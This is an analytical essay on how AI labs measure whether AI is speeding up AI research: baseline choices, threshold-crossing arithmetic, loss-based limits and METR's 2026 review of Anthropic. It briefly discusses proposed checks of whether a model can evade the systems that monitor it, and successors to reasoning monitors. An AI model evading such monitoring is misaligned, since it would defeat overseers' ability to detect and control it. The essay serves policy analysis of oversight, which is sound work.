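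A company could publish a multiplier against a fixed baseline and its best estimate of *a*(now). Suppose the fixed multiplier is 2, and AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.05 in the baseline period and multiplies it by 1.5 today. The pace without AI must have risen by a factor of 2 × 1.05 / 1.5, or 1.4. Outsiders could check whether growth in staff and computing power plausibly explains a 40% rise. If it doesn't, the company has probably underestimated how much AI is helping.

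## How the baseline moves the date a threshold is crossed

A higher baseline rate makes the crossing date later. How much later depends on how quickly progress is speeding up. The example below uses simple numbers and is not a forecast.

### One pace and three baselines

Suppose a capability index rose 8 points a year until the end of March 2024 and 15 points a year from April, roughly as Epoch AI found for its index. The older baseline periods, which end before the break, have a rate of 8 points a year. Calendar 2024 has a rate of 13.25, the average of three months at 8 and nine at 15. The period from March 2024 to October 2025 has a rate of 15, ignoring its one month before the break.

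Now suppose the pace is still 15 points a year in mid-October 2025 and doubles every year after that. The last two columns show how the dates change if the pace doubles only every two years.

| Baseline period | Points a year | 2x | 5x | 2x, slower doubling | 5x, slower doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | November 2025 | March 2027 | December 2025 | August 2028 |
| Calendar 2024 | 13.25 | August 2026 | December 2027 | June 2027 | January 2030 |
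| March 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | October 2026 | February 2028 | October 2027 | June 2030 |

Progress passes 2x almost immediately against the oldest baseline, because 15 is already 1.9 times 8, but takes a full year to do so against the newest. A trailing baseline would never give 5x here, because progress each month is only twice as fast as in the same month a year earlier.

The gaps between the rows are the same for 2x as for 5x. If the pace starts at *r*₀ and grows exponentially at rate *k*, it reaches *m* times a baseline *b* when *r*₀e^(*kt*) = *mb*, so the crossing date is:

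*t* = ln(*mb* / *r*₀) / *k*

Subtracting the dates for two baselines removes both *m* and *r*₀:

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = ln(*b*₂ / *b*₁) / *k*

When the pace doubles every year, *k* is ln 2, or 0.693. Raising the baseline from 8 to 15 delays any threshold by 0.629 / 0.693 years, or about 11 months. Raising it from 13.25 to 15 delays any threshold by about two months. If the pace doubles every two years, *k* is half as large, so the delays are twice as long, at about 22 months and four months.

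Under the formula, uncertainty about the baseline also makes the crossing date uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2024 speedup runs from 1.3x to 3.1x. With yearly doubling, choosing a baseline from after the break instead of before it could delay the crossing by four and a half to 20 months. Overestimating the current pace moves the date the other way, so a 20% overestimate would make the crossing appear about three months early.

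The delay in months is the same for every multiple, but a higher multiple means more progress during the delay. In the example, the index gains (*mb* − *r*₀) / *k* points between October 2025 and the crossing. For a 2x threshold, that is 1 point with the oldest baseline and 22 with the newest. For a 5x threshold, it is 36 and 87. The 11-month delay contains about 20 points of progress at 2x and 50 at 5x, because the index is rising much faster by the time it reaches the higher threshold. For comparison, 22 points separate GPT-4o from o3. The choice of baseline therefore matters more for a company with a high multiple.

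### A single jump in the pace

All of this assumes that the pace keeps rising. If it rises once and then stays level, *k* is zero after the jump and the formula no longer applies.

Suppose the pace jumps from 15 points a year to 28 and stays there. The multiplier is 3.5 against the oldest baseline, 2.1 against calendar 2024 and 1.9 against March 2024 to October 2025. A company using either of the first two baselines has crossed a 2x threshold, but one using the third never will. The third baseline is only 13% higher than the second, a difference that delayed the crossing by two months under exponential growth.

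The rate of progress could realistically stay level or fall. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizon growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. A company near its threshold at that point might cross it with one baseline but stop just short of it and fall back with another.

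### Delays in noticing a crossing

The table gives the dates when the actual pace reaches the threshold. Nobody can know the pace that same day, because calculating a rate requires at least two measurements some time apart.

An assessor might use the average pace over the last *W* years. When the pace is growing exponentially, this average is below the current pace by a constant factor:

average = *r*(now) × (1 − e^(−*kW*)) / (*kW*)

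If the pace doubles every year, a one-year average is 72% of the current pace and reaches any threshold 5.7 months after the current pace does. The delay is 2.9 months with a six-month window and 1.5 months with a three-month window, slightly less than half the window in each case. Under steady doubling, the delay for a given window is the same for every baseline and multiple. After a single jump, however, it depends on the baseline. In the example of a jump from 15 to 28, a one-year average passes twice the oldest baseline after four weeks but takes ten and a half months to pass twice the 2024 rate.

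Shorter windows give results sooner, but the results are noisier. The index score of a new model can easily be off by three points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them can be off by about 4.2 points. The measured pace can therefore be off by about 4.2 points a year over a one-year window and 8.5 over six months. A true pace of 30 points a year, exactly twice a baseline of 15, could then be measured as anywhere from 1.7x to 2.3x the baseline over a year, or from 1.4x to 2.6x over six months.

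The timing of releases also adds noise. Suppose a company improves steadily at 30 points a year and releases a model every four months, each 10 points better than the last. Some six-month windows contain one release and others contain two, so the measured pace alternates between 20 and 40 points a year. Against a baseline of 15, the multiplier switches between 1.3 and 2.7 even though the true pace is constant. Drawing a line from each record-setting model to the next, as Epoch AI did in one version of its data, reduces this problem, but outsiders can't draw the line until the next model comes out. In this example, they would wait up to four months, and two on average. The company can learn sooner by testing its unreleased models.

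OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last "several months". If the pace must stay at or above 5x throughout, this requirement delays the crossing date by the full length of that period, such as three or six months. If only the average must reach 5x, the delay is about half as long, because faster later months offset slower early ones.

These delays can add up. With the 2024 baseline, the pace reaches the 5x threshold in December 2027. Averaging over one year delays confirmation by 5.7 months, waiting for a release adds two, and requiring the measured pace to be sustained adds three to six. OpenAI would therefore confirm the crossing between October 2028 and January 2029, when the true pace would already be 9 to 11 times the 2024 rate. This total delay of 11 to 14 months is at least as long as the delay from replacing the oldest baseline with the newest. Anthropic can in principle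 avoid much of it, because its policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, but it then depends on the accuracy of its own forecasts.

### Whether OpenAI's fivefold threshold comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published in May 2026, estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the fivefold threshold took effect. The estimate assumes that "several months" means six months, and that the pace jumps straight from 1x to 5x and stays there.

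On those assumptions the figure should be 30 months, or two and a half years. Reaching three years would take a little over seven months. Half a year at the old pace would have produced half a year of progress anyway, so the extra progress is two years.

But assuming that the pace stops rising at 5x favors OpenAI. If the pace kept doubling every year, the six months after the crossing would contain 5 × (√2 − 1) / ln 2 years of progress, or almost exactly three. The estimate also leaves out the climb from 1x to 5x, which takes 2.3 years with yearly doubling and contains 5.8 years of progress.

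Any speedup threshold requires some of that climb, so a better test of the criticism is to compare OpenAI's 5x with Anthropic's 2x, as the post does. With the same baseline and a pace that doubles every year, the pace reaches 5x about 16 months after it reaches 2x. In between, 4.3 years' worth of progress happens, and the several months that OpenAI requires have not yet begun. Switching among the three baselines above makes a smaller difference. The post is therefore right that the high multiple delays the crossing a lot, though its arithmetic is slightly off.

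Its claim that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error is weaker. It cites an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining algorithms doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Those limits differ by a factor of 3.2, too little to make steady progress look five times as fast. An error of that size in the baseline could still move the crossing date by 20 months if the pace of progress doubles every year.

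OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the speedup, because the leading indicator in its *Preparedness Framework*, an agent that does superhuman research, has no minimum duration. The post argues that this indicator also comes too late, because by then the model already outperforms the best people, and that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognising such an agent.

The lack of a test is the more serious objection, since the leading indicator would probably come first if OpenAI could recognise it. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so making it five times as fast through labour alone would take a 19-fold speedup of the researchers. AI that could speed them up that much would probably already be superhuman at much of their work. Thousands of merely competent agents could possibly do it instead, and then the fivefold speedup might be the first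 sign. The three years of progress therefore fairly describe what happens if OpenAI misses or disputes the leading indicator, but not how the policy is supposed to work.

### Limits on capability instead of speed

A company can avoid using a baseline by setting a limit on how capable its models may become. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, an index score of 154. Suppose a company had decided then to stop at 184. It would reach the limit in two years at a steady 15 points a year, or in 15 months if that pace doubled every year. It would not need to calculate a speedup in either case. Steady progress would never cross a speedup threshold, however capable the models became.

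Measurement errors also affect absolute limits less. At the steady pace, a score that is three points too high makes the company stop about two and a half months early. With a baseline of 15 points per year, the same error can change a multiplier measured over six months by 0.4.

#### A two-month time horizon

The two-month limit in the May 2026 post is based on an estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. According to the post, the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, and making a concrete commitment in advance matters more.

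Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. The longest time horizon in April 2026 was roughly 17 hours, so it had to grow about 20-fold to reach that length. At the recent growth rate of 10x a year reported in *METR Time Horizons*, this takes 16 months, until August 2027. At the 3x a year seen before 2024, it takes until January 2029. Todd's higher estimate of 40 hours for Claude Mythos moves the August 2027 date up to March 2027.

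The post expected the limit to be about two years away. That is roughly right if two months means 1,460 hours on the clock, which time horizons growing 10x a year would reach in March 2028. METR's measure uses human working time, which gives about a quarter as many hours, so the post may have put the limit about seven months too late. The difference is this small because time horizons grow so quickly. A twofold error in measuring a model moves the date by less than four months.

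The harder problem is that nobody can currently measure a two-month horizon. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and testing a two-month limit would require tasks about 20 times as long. Establishing how long such a task takes means paying a person to work on it for two months, and repeating this with enough tasks and people to get a usable average. If time horizons grew 10x a year, they would increase by nearly half during a single attempt.

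#### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI proposed a different absolute measure in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to exceed them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. After each milestone, developers would set another limit.

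Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't propose this range as a limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki specifies neither where the first limit should be nor when it should start. If the first limit were 0.7, the timing would depend entirely on the current trend. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.7 in under five months at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate for the period since February 2026, but would take nearly three years at the 2022–2025 rate.

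Companies can share a limit on loss only if they measure loss in the same unit. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens, and loss is usually measured as the average error per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models make the same total error of 760 on a text, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses are 0.76 and 0.58, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.7. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, and several people at OpenAI quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of the models had trained on.

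It is unclear whether anyone knows which level of loss is dangerous. Mowshowitz relays a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers might therefore learn that a limit was too high only after a model had developed the ability that worried them.

Anthropic's main objection is that loss measures only pretraining. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan makes this argument with OpenAI's own models:

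| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its capability, but no maximum.

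Kaplan also warns that under a limit on loss alone, companies might pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe. Lorica reports that Anthropic's other concern is that companies could use the pause to find better training methods, and progress might then jump when the pause ended. These are strong arguments against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also asked for limits based on "other measurements", and how strongly the arguments count against his proposal depends on what those measurements are.

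Zach Stein-Perlman and Davidmanheim also disagree about how easily companies could cheat. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman thinks a company could worsen its model's loss on purpose while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known test text would be trivial, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Stein-Perlman would prefer a cap on computing power, because a limit on finished models lets algorithmic progress accumulate. Caps need no baseline either, but better algorithms weaken a cap on training computation. At the 8.4x a year Anthropic originally estimated, a company can match its old results with half the computation after four months. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to computing power because loss falls whether the gain comes from chips or algorithms. A cap that also covered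 experiments would weaken more slowly, because it would slow the search for new algorithms.

Stein-Perlman's second choice is a delay before companies may deploy new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related proposal, which Faisal describes. Companies would wait a set number of days after training before they used a model that advances the frontier for AI research. A fixed delay doesn't require measuring past progress. But if progress is five times as fast as before, a 30-day wait holds back what would have been 150 days of progress at the old pace, so the right length may depend on the current pace.

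Kaplan supports sharing data on loss but wants limits to be based on three other measurements. The first is a capability score, such as an index score, taken after all training is finished. The second is a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third is how much AI is accelerating AI research. Only the third needs a baseline, because a company can't report an acceleration without choosing a pace to compare it with.

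## Testing a twofold threshold at Anthropic in 2026

### The February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. It argued that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

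METR concluded in May that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse and its framing was poor, so METR thought it provided little evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, which is what a speedup threshold is meant to detect. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

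### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, five days after its policy began using a no-AI baseline. The model scored well above the trend on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic measured the change in trend by choosing an earlier model as the breakpoint, fitting one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and comparing the slopes.

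| Breakpoint | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model changes the result from just under the threshold to more than twice it. The baseline rate hardly changes, because it depends on many older models. Almost all the difference comes from the slope after the break.

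With the break at Opus 4.6, that slope depends on very little data. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, only 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. The two models scored about 153 and 161 on Anthropic's chart, a gain of 8 points, which is 48 points a year or about three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the new rate would have been about 2.0 times the old one. A score three points lower would have made the ratio 1.9, and a score three points higher would have made it 4.2. Starting from Opus 4.5 spreads the jump over more than four months, so the result is less sensitive to one date or one score.

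Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score fell on the old trend line. This also cast doubt on the steeper slope. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

Anthropic did not count the jump towards its threshold, partly because it had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It considered these interviews its most direct evidence but shared the details only with external reviewers.

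The second reason was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take about 40 times as much output.

That conversion is questionable. If a 40-fold speedup of researchers doubles overall progress, and progress rises as a fixed power of the speedup, a fourfold speedup makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates 1.75 times for the same fourfold speedup, which implies that a speedup of about 5.6 times would double progress. But he also doubted the fourfold figure, and in the post for Redwood Research he considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

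Under the April wording, a human discovery raises both the current rate of progress and the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, so it should leave the multiplier unchanged. With a fixed baseline, the same discovery raises only the current rate, so the multiplier goes up.

Under the July wording, the same discovery could make the threshold harder to cross by raising the fastest past rate. Suppose Anthropic counted Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as the three generations that the rule requires and credited people for all of these models' gains. The baseline would be 28.8 points a year, and a doubling would require almost 58 points a year.

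### The August report and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet" a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

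METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its review, published on 5 November, METR therefore considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

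The numerical disagreement is tiny, since a baseline only 1.5% lower would turn 1.97 into 2, and neither side can measure a baseline that precisely. If the pace of progress were doubling every year, it would rise from 1.97 to 2 in about eight days. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so with an estimate this close to the threshold, Anthropic needed to forecast as well as measure. Its position is defensible if 1.97 was probably too high, but "not yet" gave the public little idea of how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

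Nobody outside the company had to check this wording before publication. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review but had not. METR's review was part of a larger investigation that began two days before the report came out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

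METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

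METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

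The access also let METR date models by when they became available to most of Anthropic's employees, rather than by when they were released. This method puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline begins with the release of Claude 3 Opus and ends shortly before Claude Opus 4.5, where Anthropic's scores seem to start rising faster. This was probably the longest fairly steady stretch for which Anthropic had comparable scores. It also roughly fits the July wording, because it covers several generations of models and AI contributed little to Anthropic's research for most of it.

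METR also described the result as Anthropic having made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That two-year period begins five months before METR's baseline, and progress across the industry was slower in those months. If Anthropic had followed the industry's trend, its average pace over the two years would have been about 14 points a year instead of 15, making the twofold threshold slightly easier to meet.

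### How the estimate changes with the analysis

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period. Other ways of analysing the data give quite different results.

| Analysis | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x |
| The same, with a 95% interval for errors in the scores | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
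| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| dprkay's fit, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69x |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Errors in old scores matter about as much as errors in new ones. A three-point error in the score at one end of the 19-month baseline changes the baseline slope by about 1.9 points a year, or 12%. The same error at one end of the latest 12 months changes the current slope by about 10%.

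The index assumes a certain distribution of task difficulty, which determines how much progress a point represents at different places on the scale. Anthropic's older models score lower than its newest ones. A multiplier of 1.9 falls to 1.1 if recent points represent 58% as much progress as older points, and rises to 2.9 if they represent 53% more. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. More precise scores would therefore not settle the question.

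**Other developers.** METR offers two possible explanations for the fall to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the baseline rate too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, so comparing their models on the same benchmarks could understate Anthropic's recent gains. If the first explanation accounts for the whole difference and the current pace is right, the baseline should be about 21 points a year instead of 15.

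METR also acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. This fits nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic gained from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x. With those models included, he writes, Mythos Preview could no longer be explained as a single jump followed by a return to the old trend, as it still could in April. Outsiders who had only the released models would have measured a slower pace.

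Scores could have jumped once and also started rising faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) tests this by redrawing METR's chart with a line that can break at Mythos. An unbroken straight line has to tilt upwards to include a jump, so allowing a break attributes less of the rise to a steeper slope. The new slope is then 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to put the model to use.

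dprkay also fitted the Opus models separately and found that they were improving by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Both trends can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was using Mythos to train its Opus models, which would let them catch up temporarily. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress ran at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2x.

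METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR was unsure how far it extends to messier work, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks.

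### The same pace against older baselines

The trend on METR's chart since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. Dividing that by 1.9 gives a baseline of about 15.3, close to the 15.5 that Anthropic reported in April for the models before Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI's rates for the industry allow a rough comparison with older periods. The table assumes that a point on Anthropic's index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch AI's. The last column uses a current pace of 21.4 points a year, in case the main estimate is too high and the lower multiplier of 1.4 is right.

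| Baseline period | Baseline, points a year | Multiplier at 29 points a year | Multiplier at 21.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to early 2024, if scores rose 4 points a year before December 2021 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| The same, if they rose 8.3 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| The same, if they rose 12 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Calendar 2024 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

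Against Anthropic's original baseline period, progress has at least doubled in every case. The missing scores for 2018–2021 no longer affect whether it has doubled, but they make the size of the speedup very uncertain. The result is close to the threshold only with the newer baselines. A company using the 2024 rate with OpenAI's multiple of 5 would need about 68 points a year to reach the threshold, more than twice Anthropic's current pace.

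Older industry baselines also avoid the uncertainty about Anthropic's own progress in 2024 and 2025. If METR's multiplier falls to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the current pace is still 29 points a year, so the third column still applies to the older periods.

These figures are rough because they compare one company with the whole industry and one index with another that uses different benchmarks. They also don't show that Anthropic would have crossed its original threshold, which concerned effective compute and the world's most capable model. But with the middle assumption about the missing years, switching from the 2018–2024 baseline to the fastest recent rate lowered the multiplier from 3.5 to 1.9.

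### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

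In informal Slack polls in October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Whether a 12-fold speedup meets the twofold threshold depends on which of the two conversions from April is used. It makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's conversion and about 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's.

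Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues that METR's findings meet both conditions of Anthropic's threshold, because progress has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main cause.

Cotra compares the current pace with the historical rate. The July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect *today* without significant help from AI. If the other 20% of the acceleration came from people and computing power, the rate expected without that help has risen too.

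Let *m* be the multiplier against METR's baseline and *p* be AI's share of the increase. If the baseline period had no AI help, the pace today without AI would be 1 + (1 − *p*)(*m* − 1) times the baseline. The multiplier against that pace is then:

*m* / [1 + (1 − *p*)(*m* − 1)]

With METR's central figures, *m* is 2 and *p* is 0.8. The pace without AI would be 1.2 times the baseline, so the multiplier would be 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. On this reading, Anthropic had passed the historical test but not the no-AI test, so it had not yet crossed the threshold. With AI's share at 80%, *m* would have to reach 2.67 for Anthropic to cross it. That is within METR's plausible range but well above its best estimate.

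Whether the threshold is crossed depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused all of it, an *m* of 2 would be enough. If AI caused half or less, the no-AI multiplier could not reach 2, however fast progress became. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, which would rule out a crossing on this calculation.

The calculation also assumes that human researchers could have kept up the baseline pace. If ideas have become harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed, and the multiplier would be higher. For example, if other factors had sped up research by 20% but harder problems had slowed it by the same factor, the pace without AI would still equal the baseline and Anthropic would be at 2x. METR's results therefore make it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October, but they don't establish it.

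### Redactions and responses

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence and to list the kinds of evidence involved. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

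These redactions make the baseline harder to check. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress for both periods would have provided a second measure of the acceleration, independent of the benchmark scores. The reasons behind the 80% estimate are also missing. In one interview that dprkay quotes, an Anthropic researcher favours a non-AI explanation for the speedup, but the explanation is redacted. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

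Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to determine by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors.

Some outside researchers had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's estimate, partly because Anthropic had already reported a speedup of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. He suggested that Congress obtain the full assessment and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

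Many forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such changes by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but notes that many sceptics remained.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. A doubling of the pace through extra research labour would rule out the view that shortages of computing power had already made such labour nearly useless, but those shortages could still become severe later. Davidson also thinks some of the recent speedup came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from greater research effort.
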